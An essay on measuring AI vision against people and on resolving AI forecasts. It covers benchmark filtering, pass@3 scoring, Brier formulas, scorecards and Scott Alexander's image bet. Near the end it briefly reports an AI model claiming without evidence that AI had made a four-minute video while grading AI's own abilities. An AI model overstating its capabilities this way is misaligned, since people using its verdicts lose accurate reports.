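General-purpose models, which take both pictures and text, also make mistakes on ordinary, unaltered pictures. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions that adults can answer by looking at a picture but that models often get wrong. The team, based mainly at ByteDance, published it in November.

Every question had to be clearly worded and have a single right answer that the picture alone supported. People had to be able to solve it, and the answer had to be impossible to guess from the text alone. To test whether people could solve it, three adults each had 60 seconds and could zoom in, and all three had to be right. If one of them was wrong only because of a slip, the question could stay after another independent review. The team then dropped questions that were already too easy for models.

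Eight models had three tries at each remaining question, and a question counted as solved if any of them was right. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 65.6%, followed by Qwen 3.8 Max with 63.9%. The weakest model solved 24.0%. GPT-6 Astra solved 84% of the 25 questions about tracing lines and 82.5% of those about shapes and charts, but only 27.5% of the 131 counting questions. No other model did better on counting.

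In one picture, 106 rings had the same color as a marked ring. GPT-6 Astra counted 56, then 78, then 121. It also read the made-up word "cirto", in a bubble shaped like an explosion, as "Grito" (Spanish for "shout") all three times. The misreading is better evidence of failure on an easy task, because counting 106 rings in 60 seconds means finding nearly two a second, which is not clearly easy for people.

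### Other tests from 2026

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with three children aged six and seven on 500 questions about tasks such as reading clocks, tracing paths and fitting jigsaw pieces. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drew on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development for a similar test of 388 questions. The benchmark in *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), called VIA-Bench, has 1,004 questions about optical illusions and oddities such as a six-fingered hand.

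In *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students on an AI course for questions that seemed easy but that leading chatbots got wrong. They kept 235, of which 43 combine a picture with a written answer. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) introduced ActiveVision, a set of 85 questions that require scanning a picture, for instance to count its separate connected shapes.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested what people infer from a scene beyond what it shows. Their 522 questions include whether a car would fit between two parked ones and why someone in a video stops running after a bus.

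| Test | Published | People | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| KidVis | January 2026 | 95.3% (three children) | GPT-5, 67.3% |
| BabyVision | January 2026 | 94.1% (adults) | Gemini 3 Pro, 49.7% |
| VIA-Bench | February 2026 | 93.3% | Gemini 3 Pro, 69.2% |
| Blind-Spots-Bench, picture questions | July 2026 | No human baseline | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 66.9% |
| ActiveVision | July 2026 | 96.1% (three people) | GPT-5.5, 10.6% |
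| Humanity's Sixth Sense | October 2026 | 93.1% (20 people) | GPT-6 Astra, 53.6% |
| HumanSightBench | November 2026 | No overall score | GPT-6 Astra, 65.6% with three tries |

The first five results predate GPT-6 Astra, and those from January and February are several model generations old. Even the last two don't cover the newest models, and HumanSightBench included no Claude or Gemini model. The age of the scores matters because progress has been fast. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, GPT-6 Astra scored 23.6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that scored 30.0%.

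### Wrong answers from causes other than eyesight

A low score can also come from how the testers presented the pictures or read the answers. *ResVision* (2026) describes a better way to resize pictures and let a model inspect parts of them. With this method, four models' average score on BabyVision's questions about fine detail rose from 42.3% to 78.1%, but their average on questions about following lines and paths rose only from 40.0% to 50.7%. Over all 388 questions, the average rose from about 44% to 72%, so much of the original gap came from the testing setup.

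Guo and colleagues found something similar when they let models use software tools to re-examine a scene. On 388 of their questions, Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 41.2% to 57.7%. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with tools, at 59.3%. Tools helped models find clues they had missed, but hardly reduced errors about depth, such as treating two objects that overlap in the picture as lined up in space.

On VIA-Bench, the grading method can change a model's score substantially. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.9% on motion illusions when a program searched for answers in the required format, and 99.4% when another model graded the same responses. Its overall score of 69.2% averages the two methods. A model can also answer correctly without the images, as GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, did on 88% of the motion questions, presumably by relying on the fact that still images only seem to move.

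Failures on the oddities in VIA-Bench are harder to explain away. People got 87% of them right, while Gemini 3 Pro got about 44% under either grading method. Hou and colleagues note that models often count five fingers on a six-fingered hand, which suggests that they answer based on what hands usually look like.

### How filtering widens the gap

Su and colleagues removed questions that models found easy to keep the benchmark from saturating, but this also lowers models' scores. Suppose people find 10,000 pictures easy, and a model gets 9,700 of them right, or 97%. If a filter keeps all 300 failures and only 200 of the successes, the model gets 200 of the remaining 500 right, or 40%. The filter alone increases the lead of people who get everything right from 3 points to 60.

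More generally, let p be the model's accuracy before filtering and r the share of its successes that the filter keeps. If the filter keeps every failure, the score afterwards is

s = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

The original accuracy is p = s / (s + r(1 − s)), where s is the benchmark score and r is the fraction of successes the filter kept. A score of 40% means an original accuracy of 40% if the filter removed nothing (r = 1), but about 97% if it kept only 2% of the successes (r = 0.02). Calculating the original accuracy from the benchmark score therefore requires knowing r.

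Su and colleagues don't report which models they used for screening, what score made a question too easy, or how many questions they dropped. GPT-6 Astra solved about 1,887 of the 2,876 questions that remain. If the team dropped 1,000 questions and GPT-6 Astra could solve them all, it would score 74.5% on the full set. If the team dropped 10,000, it would score 92.3%. The team cautions that the scores apply to the questions it kept and aren't estimates of how often models make mistakes in everyday life.

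Question selection may explain an apparent conflict between two studies. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), a broad survey of GPT-6 Astra and its rivals, reports that leading models read text in images about as well as people or better. But GPT-6 Astra solved only 58.0% of the reading questions on HumanSightBench. A model can read nearly all the text it meets and still do badly on a test that leaves out most of the text it can read.

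Filtering can also make comparisons between models unfair. A second model that also solved 97% of the 10,000 pictures but shared none of the first model's failures would get about 98.8% of the 500 filtered questions right, compared with 40% for the first model. Real models share many failures, so the difference would be smaller.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured this effect for benchmarks that several models filter by vote. Suppose eight models vote, and the filter removes a question if at least four solve it. One model's vote changes the result only when exactly three of the other seven solve the question. In that case, the filter removes the question if the model solves it and keeps it if the model fails. The model's vote can therefore never raise its score on the remaining questions.

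On a coding benchmark, Li found that models scored 4.07 points lower on average when they voted in a panel of eight than when an outside model voted in their place. With 96 voters, the drop was 0.39 points. It was also about a third as large when Li scored the models on a differently worded version of the tasks. These figures come from code, so they may not apply to pictures. But if GPT-5.6 Sol helped to screen HumanSightBench and GPT-6 Astra did not, the rise from 37.2% to 65.6% between them overstates the progress.

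Adversarial filtering lowers model scores. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reported that a filter called AFLite typically cut accuracy by 15% to 35%. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that using a stronger model as the filter lowered the scores of every model tested, and could especially lower the scores of models built from the same base as the filter.

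The 2020 paper argues that the lower scores are more accurate because ordinary test sets contain a lot of redundancy. This argument is good when models solve the easy questions by a shortcut, such as guessing from the wording. It is weaker for HumanSightBench, where the team had already removed questions that could be answered without the picture. The easy questions the team dropped afterwards may well have been ones that models answered correctly from the picture.

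Filtering can't explain every gap in the table. Chen and colleagues chose the BabyVision questions by human review, and Guo and colleagues did the same for Humanity's Sixth Sense, where people led GPT-6 Astra by 39.5 points. But people can select for model failures too. The students behind Blind-Spots-Bench supplied questions because chatbots failed them in October 2025, and Santelmo and colleagues then removed some that models solved easily. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) drew 6,665 of the 10,718 scoring checks in *PerceptionRubrics* from models' mistakes.

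Selection can raise the human score as well. Guo and colleagues kept only 522 of 3,466 draft questions, dropping some because reviewers disagreed about the answer. Dropping those questions makes the answer key fair, but it also removes many of the questions on which people would have lost points.

### What a pass@3 score means

HumanSightBench reports pass@3, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in three tries. This is never lower than the model's average accuracy on a single try, and is often much higher. GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 is 65.6%, so its single-try accuracy could be anywhere from 21.9%, if it got each solved question right only once, to 65.6%, if it got each one right all three times. For counting, the range is 9.2% to 27.5%.

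If a model has the same chance p of being right on every try at every question, and its tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 30% of the time would have a pass@3 of 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%, if its tries were independent. That is almost exactly GPT-6 Astra's score, but real models tend to repeat their answers, so its single-try accuracy is probably well above 30%. On the picture questions in Blind-Spots-Bench, the three best models had single-try accuracy between 77% and 87% of their pass@4. The same ratios would put GPT-6 Astra's single-try accuracy on HumanSightBench between 51% and 57%, though this is a rough guess from other models and other questions.

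Extra tries can also change which model comes first. On those picture questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro led on single-try accuracy (66.9% to 64.5%), but Gemini 3 Flash led on pass@4 (83.7% to 76.7%). There were only 43 questions, so the pass@4 gap is three questions, and chance could explain either lead. Still, a forecast about "the best model" could resolve differently depending on the measure.

A model is more likely to guess the right answer when it gets more tries. One HumanSightBench question asks which way a cartoon fox is looking and offers five answers. Three independent random guesses would include the right one 48.8% of the time. The extra tries would help a user less, because someone who can't see the picture can't tell which of three different answers to trust.

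HumanSightBench counts a model as correct if it gets one right answer in three tries, but a question was normally included only if all three adults who checked it answered correctly. If each adult independently has a 90% chance of answering a certain kind of question correctly, all three will be right on 72.9% of such questions, and at least one will be right on 99.9%. The inclusion rule therefore selects questions on which people happened to do well, and it would be wrong to treat their perfect record on those questions as a human baseline of 100%.

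This selection and the removal of easy questions make people look better relative to models, while the three tries make models look better. There is no reason to think these biases cancel out. A fairer comparison would give new people and the models the same questions, with one try at each.

### What the failures still prove

Removing easy questions from a benchmark can make failures look more common than they are, but it can't create them. GPT-6 Astra missed about 989 HumanSightBench questions in all three tries. Some of these may be grading errors, since another AI model marked the answers and Su and colleagues report no human audit of its decisions. But grading errors seem unlikely to explain most of the misses. On this evidence, the claim that models no longer fail on anything people find easy is false.

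The evidence is strongest for counting, where models do badly on tests that different teams built in different ways. The eight models tested on HumanSightBench solved between 4.6% and 27.5% of the counting questions, even with three tries. ActiveVision has two counting tasks with five questions each. None of the six models tested got more than one question right on either task, while people got nearly all of them right. On Blind-Spots-Bench, the best score on 21 counting questions was 57.1%.

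Models do better on another benchmark, PerceptionBench. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) lists counting scores from 43.6% to 62.4% for eight models on its September leaderboard. The weakness is therefore widespread, but its size depends heavily on the pictures. None of these figures measures how often a model would miscount the chairs in a photograph of a kitchen.

Some counting errors may come from a poor counting method rather than poor vision. The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) reports that leading models often match or beat specialized counting programs when told to locate each object before counting. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that simple tools for marking a picture let one mid-range model count fifty dots exactly, where it had previously guessed. Most of the other models did no better with the tools, or did worse.

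### Measuring how common the failures are

To measure how often models fail, researchers would need a random sample of the pictures and questions that people actually give them, with none removed because of how models perform on them. Even apart from its filter, HumanSightBench is a poor guide to this mix, because its shares of each task reflect what the team managed to collect. Reading text and interpreting shapes or charts make up 70.9% of its questions, and counting makes up 4.6%. A sample from a phone assistant for blind people would look very different from one taken in a warehouse.

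One group of people would write the answer key, and another would take the test. The second group and the models would see the same pictures at the same resolution, with the same freedom to zoom, the same tools, and one try at each question. Questions that the second group got wrong would stay in unless the answer key was faulty. The researchers could then report error rates for people and models side by side, overall and for each kind of task.

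Such a test needs a large sample because failures may be rare. If a model gets 3% of 1,000 questions wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 1.9% to 4.1%. If people get 2% wrong, the one-percentage-point difference would reach the usual threshold of statistical significance at about 1,900 questions, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. To compare error rates on counting alone, the researchers would need about that many counting questions, and a random sample might contain few of them. They could add more if they gave each one less weight in the overall score.

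The makers of existing benchmarks could help with much less effort by publishing the questions they removed and how each screening model answered them. Anyone could then test a new model on the full set. This would show how large a gap the filter had produced, though not how often models fail in everyday use.

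## Turning mixed evidence into a verdict

A resolver with scores from all four kinds of test still needs a rule for combining them, because different rules can give opposite verdicts on the same scores. To put the tests for "match human vision" on a common scale, the resolver can divide the machine's score on each test by the human score and count anything above 1 as 1, which gives four ratios.

| Component | Machine score | Human score | Ratio |
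|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 98.6%, best model on ImageNet images with rechecked labels | 97.4%, best of five trained labellers | 1 |
| Unfamiliar images | 67.5%, EVA on LAION-C | 47.0%, average person | 1 |
| Adversarial accuracy | 73.71%, most robust classifier on CIFAR-10 | About 90%, three viewers | 0.82 |
| Easy visual tasks | 65.6%, GPT-6 Astra on HumanSightBench, with three tries | None published, so counted as 100% | 0.66 |

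The average is 0.87. Without the cap at 1, the ratio for unfamiliar images would be 1.44 and the average would be 0.98, so a large lead on distorted photographs would hide most of the shortfall on attacks and easy tasks.

Accuracy ratios can also make a gap look smaller than it is. In the test by Bartoldson and colleagues, removing the invalid images hardly changes the ratio of classifier accuracy to human accuracy (0.81 before, 0.82 after). But the classifier made 2.8 times as many errors as people on the full set, and 5.8 times as many on the valid images. If a forecast promised "no more mistakes than people", the resolver should compare errors.

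### Rules for combining the scores

The simplest rule is to use only the headline benchmark, which gives a verdict of yes on ImageNet. Anyone can look up the result, and there are no weights to argue about. But the rule favors forecasters who predicted success, because developers can tune their systems to a famous test.

A stricter rule requires the machine to pass every component. This is closer to what most people mean by "match human vision", since a person who named objects well but couldn't count them would seem to have something wrong with their sight. The rule favors skeptics, and each added component makes success less likely. If a machine and people were equally good at four tests, the machine would by chance score slightly behind on about half of them, and would pass all four only about one time in 16. The rule therefore needs a margin, such as a ratio of at least 0.98. Ratios of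 0.82 and 0.66 fail any sensible margin, so the verdict is no.

Averaging uses all the evidence and lets strengths make up for weaknesses. But whoever picks the threshold can decide the verdict. An average of 0.87 passes at 0.85 and fails at 0.90, and there is little reason to prefer either threshold. The scale is also misleading, because a machine that failed every easy task would still average 0.70 if its other ratios stayed the same.

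How the resolver groups the results can matter as much as the threshold. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with the pace in their own scenario. Progress was at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when they averaged by category. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figures, although a July update with more data put the pace at about 75%. Grouping makes less difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on HumanSightBench. Su and colleagues report 65.6% if every question counts equally, 64.9% if each of the seven categories does, and 67.2% if each of the 21 abilities does. Kimi K2.6's score varies more, from 36.4% to 42.2%.

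A resolver can instead weight each component by how often it comes up in use. This is the most useful rule for someone deciding whether to buy a system, and machines do better under it when their weak spots rarely come up. Suppose the inputs to a program for sorting family photographs are 80% standard pictures, 15% unfamiliar ones and 5% easy visual tasks, with no attacks. Its weighted average is 0.98. For an assistant that describes things to blind people, the shares might be 30%, 10% and 60%, which gives 0.80. That is probably too low, because HumanSightBench's filtering lowers the machine's score. The weights also ignore how serious each error is, and misreading a medicine label is much worse than misfiling a holiday picture.

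Under a worst-case standard, the verdict depends on the system's worst result, and testers may keep looking for new weaknesses. This suits forecasts about security work, because attackers will also look for weaknesses. It favors skeptics even more than the every-component rule, since the worst score falls as the tester divides the tasks more finely. GPT-6 Astra scores 65.6% on easy tasks overall, 31.7% on its weakest category and 27.5% on its weakest ability, which is counting. It scores zero on its worst single question, as most people would on theirs. A resolver who uses this standard should fix the categories in advance and measure people on the same ones.

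Partial credit preserves information that a yes or no would lose, such as that a forecaster was right about photographs and wrong about counting. But it favors people who make bold forecasts, since something usually happens in the direction they predicted. It also rewards splitting a claim into parts. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), volunteers graded 172 predictions for 2009 by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. One was that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and another was that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who marked the first false and the second true objected that they were one prediction. Grading them separately gives Kurzweil one success out of two, while grading them together gives him a single failure.

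The resolver can also decide that a forecast cannot be judged. This verdict is right if a missing score or definition could change the answer, but not if the evidence is merely mixed. Overusing it favors vague forecasters, because an unjudged forecast never hurts their record. Resolvers can guard against this by stating in advance what evidence would settle the forecast. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for eight predictions from an essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. It marks three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and lists what would change each verdict.

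### One system or several

The four ratios come from four different systems. The robust classifier, for example, can only choose among ten labels, so it could not read a word or count rings. The average of 0.87 therefore doesn't describe any existing system, which matters if a forecast requires one system to do everything.

Of the four systems, only GPT-6 Astra has a score on the easy tasks, 0.66, and it has no comparable score on the other three components. Its average could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.91, so an averaging rule with a threshold of 0.85 or 0.90 cannot settle the single-system forecast. The every-component rule still gives a no, because high scores on the other components could not make up for the 0.66.

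A clause that allows several systems has the opposite effect. In an earlier round of testing on HumanSightBench, 84% of the questions were solved by at least one of eight models. Using 0.84 instead of 0.66 raises the average to 0.91, enough to pass at 0.90. But a question counted as solved if only one of up to 24 answers was right.

The 0.66 is also the least reliable of the four ratios, because the benchmark filtered its questions and allows three tries at each. If the filter removed 10,000 questions that GPT-6 Astra could solve, the corrected average would be 0.94. If it removed no such questions, and the model had only one try per question, the average would probably be between 0.83 and 0.85. Uncertainty about this one ratio is therefore enough to change the verdict at either threshold.

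Most of these rules suit a particular reading of the forecast. The headline rule suits a forecaster who meant ImageNet, weighting by use suits a claim about a particular job, and a worst-case standard suits a claim that machines could replace human sight even where people try to fool them. For a forecast that says only that machines will "match human vision", the best default is the every-component rule with a small margin, excluding deliberate attacks. Under that rule the verdict is no, because models fall short on the easy tasks. This verdict doesn't depend on how HumanSightBench was filtered, since GPT-6 Astra's ratio is only 0.58 on Humanity's Sixth Sense, where human reviewers chose the questions.

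### Scoring a partial verdict

Suppose a forecaster gave a probability of f = 0.8 and the resolver decides that the forecast was q = 0.6 true. The two natural ways to extend the Brier score give very different results.

The squared distance treats the verdict as an outcome between 0 and 1:

(f − q)² = (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04

The expected Brier score treats the verdict as a 60% chance of a yes and a 40% chance of a no:

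q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28

Multiplying out the second formula shows where the difference comes from:

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q − 2qf + f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected Brier score is always higher by q(1 − q), which here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This difference is zero for a plain yes or no and largest, at 0.25, when q is 0.5.

The extra term doesn't contain f, so if two people forecast the same question, the choice of formula changes both of their scores by the same amount and can't change who did better. The choice matters when a resolver compares people who answered different questions, or averages partial verdicts with plain ones. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question resolved yes or no. On a question resolved at 0.5, the squared distance gives this person a perfect score of 0, while the expected Brier score is still 0.25. Squared distance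 therefore makes anyone whose record contains many partial verdicts look better than they should.

The better formula depends on what the 0.6 means. The expected Brier score is right if 0.6 means that three of five judges say yes, because it is the average of the five scores the forecaster would get. It is also right if 0.6 is the resolver's probability that the forecaster meant the reading that came true. Squared distance suits a forecast of an amount, such as the share of hospitals that will use a program. Since "80% likely" is a probability that something will happen, the expected Brier score is usually fairer for AI forecasts.

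The average ratio of 0.87 is not a suitable value for q. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 37.2% on HumanSightBench, but using its score would only lower the average to 0.80. It would be strange to call the forecast 80% true when the model failed most of the easy questions. A resolver who wants to give partial credit should set the rule beforehand, such as 0.5 for passing all but one component.

### The State of AI Report's scorecard

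Public scorekeepers rarely use these formulas, because many of the forecasts they grade have no stated probability. They count successes instead, so the result depends on how they treat partial verdicts. The State of AI Report, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends each edition with forecasts for the next 12 months and grades them a year later as hits, partials or misses. A partial is a forecast that got the direction right but missed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved.

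| Forecasts graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Partials count as 0 | Partials count as ½ | Partials count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59, as of July 2026 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 69, after the 2026 edition | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The report publishes the rates with no credit and with half credit for partial verdicts. With no credit, the record got worse by about five percentage points, while with full credit it got slightly better. The direction changes because half of the ten newest verdicts are partial. The forecasts from 2024 and 2025 both score 70% with full credit, but with no credit they score 50% and 20% respectively.

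Some of the State of AI Report's verdicts don't fit its own definitions. One forecast, listed in *AI predictions for 2027*, was that small image classifiers would match the best ImageNet accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth as many parameters. The best candidate scored 89.53% with about a fifth as many. The report graded this a hit, commenting that the model had "almost matched" the record, although its rules define a partial as a threshold approached but not crossed. In another year it graded one forecast a partial with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time" and another a miss with the comment "Not quite yet — let's give it another year".

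A forecast can also come due for grading before its outcome is known. Benaich (2026) announced *The State of AI Report 2026* on October 8. One of the forecasts due for grading was that opposition to data centers would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections, which were still a month away. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* gave this forecast a partial grade because the effect on the results was unresolved. "Too early to judge" would have been more accurate, since a partial grade normally means that a condition failed.

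The authors grade themselves, and warn readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion". They also publish a reason for every verdict, which lets readers spot these inconsistencies. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, a review of the previous edition, called its score of 5 out of 10 "tough but fair" and said the authors could have got away with claiming 7. Counting both of that year's partials as hits would have given them that score.

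Self-grading can produce much larger errors. Kurzweil graded 108 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 102 (94%) as correct. One group of Armstrong's volunteers judged 42% true or weakly true and another judged 30%, so outside graders also disagreed with each other. Some of the difference between Kurzweil's result and theirs may come from how the graders divided the predictions and read vague words. Slightly more than 10% of the volunteers' verdicts were "cannot decide". The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* covered near misses on dates, a common source of disagreement. Graders were to count a forecast of a major pandemic "in 2018" as false or weakly false, but one "around 2018" as true or weakly true.

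The State of AI Report's newest list includes a forecast that reads, in full, "AGI 2027", and nobody can grade it under any of these rules. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that the report gives no definition, so in a year one person could say that AGI had arrived and another that it was far off, and neither could be proved wrong. Lee also considers the defense that experts don't agree on a definition and that choosing one largely decides the answer. Forecasters can handle that problem by publishing several definitions with a date for each, so it doesn't justify publishing none.

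### "Mostly false" and "beaten in spirit"

Partial verdicts can be ambiguous when graders use words instead of numbers. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, graded this "Mostly false, though jagged capabilities make evaluation difficult". Capabilities are jagged when a system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. "Mostly" could mean that part of the forecast came true, or that the reviewer wasn't sure of the verdict. Jagged capabilities would cause no difficulty under an every-component rule, because one ordinary task on which AI did worse than people would make the forecast false.

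The same review is clearer about a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. It calls this "False in the relevant sense" and adds that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Readers who think Amodei meant lines of code can see where they disagree with the review.

The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra shows her reasoning in more detail. In January 2026 she named five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones she put at about 20%. She scored all ten in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

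| Task for AI | Forecast | Verdict on August 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Achieved |
| Organize a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | Not yet, but on track |
| Make a simple two-hour visual novel game | 80% | Probably achieved |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Achieved |
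| Play Slay the Spire 2, a new card game, like a top player | 20% | Not yet |
| Organize a wedding with 100 guests | 20% | Clearly not |
| Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | 20% | Not yet, but possible by the end of the year |
| Make a ten-hour text adventure or an excellent visual novel | 20% | Not yet |
| Write a paper that a top mathematics or computer science journal could publish | 20% | Ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit" |

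Cotra writes "falsified" when AI has achieved a task, even one she expected it to achieve. A reader who took the word literally would mark her Pokémon forecast wrong even though it came true. The "not yet" verdicts are provisional until the forecasts' deadline of December 31, because a single success before then would settle the forecast.

The mathematics forecast is the hardest to judge. By August, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers had verified. Cotra at first decided that AI had reached the milestone. Several people replied that AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself, and the forecast did say "write a paper". She concluded that the wording left the outcome ambiguous, but that she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics. Her account of her intent is fairly credible because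 it makes her forecast look worse, since she had given the task only a 20% chance.

If AI does none of the other four hard tasks by the deadline, her average Brier score on the five 20% forecasts will be 0.04 if the mathematics forecast resolves no and 0.16 if it resolves yes. If it resolves at 0.5, her average will be 0.05 if that forecast is scored by its squared distance from 0.5, or 0.10 if it is scored by the expected Brier score. Papers that appear between August and the deadline could still remove the ambiguity.

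In January, Cotra proposed in Planned Obsolescence to settle hard-to-test tasks by "the best judgment of my friends who really understand current AI capabilities", but in August she delegated much of the work to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable's verdict was that AI had probably organized a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it. Sol's was that it probably hadn't, and Cotra leaned towards Sol. Fable also answered at first that AI had made the four-minute video, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Anyone who resolves forecasts with AI should ask for the evidence behind each verdict, especially when the model is grading its own abilities.

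Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she notes that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

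## How disputes over resolution have gone

Cotra could reconsider her verdict on the mathematics forecast alone because nobody had bet against it. Agreeing on a verdict is harder when somebody has bet against the forecast, when many people's track records depend on the result, or when a company profits from a "yes".

### Scott Alexander's bet on image composition

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter named Vitor $100 that within three years AI would master image composition, which means fitting the parts of a scene together as the request describes. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had just come out and was bad at this. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it often put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to solve most such problems. Vitor thought a solution would require an internal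 model of the world, which these systems lacked.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On June 1, 2025, the two would give five prompts to the best image generator of the day, which Alexander would choose:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library has a raven on her shoulder, and the raven has a key in its mouth.
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat.
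3. Digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball.

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten had the scene "correct in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

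Allowing ten tries per prompt makes these terms much easier to meet. Suppose a model gets each scene right only 10% of the time, and its images are independent. It has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries on a given prompt, and a 77% chance of succeeding on at least three of the five prompts. A win would therefore show that a model could sometimes compose these scenes, but not that it could do so reliably.

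Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. Researchers and testers had helped him run the prompts on newer models, and he judged that Google's Imagen had got three of the five prompts right: the cat, the llama and the basketball. Parti, another Google model, got two right. It got a third right on its eleventh image, which he didn't count.

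Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander replaced everyone in the prompts with robots. The terms didn't cover this, so he had to decide what counted as a robot farmer. He accepted a robot in a little hat, because the switch to robots had complicated the task and he supposed that Imagen would have drawn a human farmer just as well as it drew robots. He may have been right, but this was untested. He had applied the terms strictly to Parti but gave Imagen some leeway. In 2025 he wrote that "we agreed" on the robots, but his 2022 post describes them as a workaround and doesn't mention asking Vitor.

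Readers protested, and Surge AI, a company that pays people to label data and grade AI output, offered to check. It asked ten raters whether each picture accurately showed what its prompt described. The best cat picture got nine votes, and two other cat pictures got seven each. The best llama picture got only five, partly because the object at the llama's rear looked more like a globe than a bell. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. One more vote would have given the llama picture a majority, but Imagen would still have met only two prompts.

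Surge also showed raters the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. None of the guesses it published mentioned a bell on the llama's tail or lipstick on the fox. This method keeps raters from seeing what they expect to see, though people also leave out details that are there. In another test, 20 raters compared Imagen's pictures with DALL-E 2's. They slightly preferred DALL-E 2 on the farmer prompt, which Alexander had counted as a success for Imagen and a failure for DALL-E 2. He accepted Surge's verdict and agreed to wait until 2025.

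Metaculus then posted a public forecasting question on the bet, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), with Edwin Chen, the head of Surge, as the judge. Its 85 forecasters put the chance of a yes at about 90%. Alexander mentions a figure of 62% from prediction markets.

In January 2024 Surge AI tested two newer models, with five raters for each image. All 50 of Midjourney's images failed. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine of ten images and the farmer in two, but never the raven or the llama. Two of its astronaut pictures came close. In one, the fox wore red lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but people who described the picture without knowing the prompt mentioned a cherry or a tongue, not lipstick. Chen rejected both, so DALL-E 3 had satisfied only two prompts and the Metaculus question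 resolved no.

If Chen had accepted either picture, the answer would have been yes. The decision depended on how an astronaut held a fox, and it gave a forecaster who had said 90% a Brier score of 0.81 instead of 0.01. Some prediction market users were furious, but the question named Chen as the judge, and Surge had already shown how strictly it graded. The forecasters may have been nearly right about how fast image models would improve but expected Chen to be more lenient.

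A forum post in December 2024 gave a newer Google model, Imagen 3, four out of five. Alexander later checked a claim from that month about the same model and counted three, because the fox had no lipstick and the raven picture wasn't stained glass. Three was enough to win, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm it, so he let the bet run to its end. On June 1, 2025, a reader ran the prompts on ChatGPT's 4o model, which got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. The ball's color didn't affect the result, since the other four prompts had succeeded.

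The clause "correct in every particular" failed because, though strict, it doesn't say how red a red basketball must be or whether a robot can be a farmer. The terms named a judge only for disagreements between the two bettors. In 2022 readers raised the objections, and the company that settled them had no role in the terms. A vague standard causes the most trouble when systems are close to meeting it. Almost every detail of the 2022 and 2024 pictures needed a ruling, while the 2025 pictures needed very little judging.

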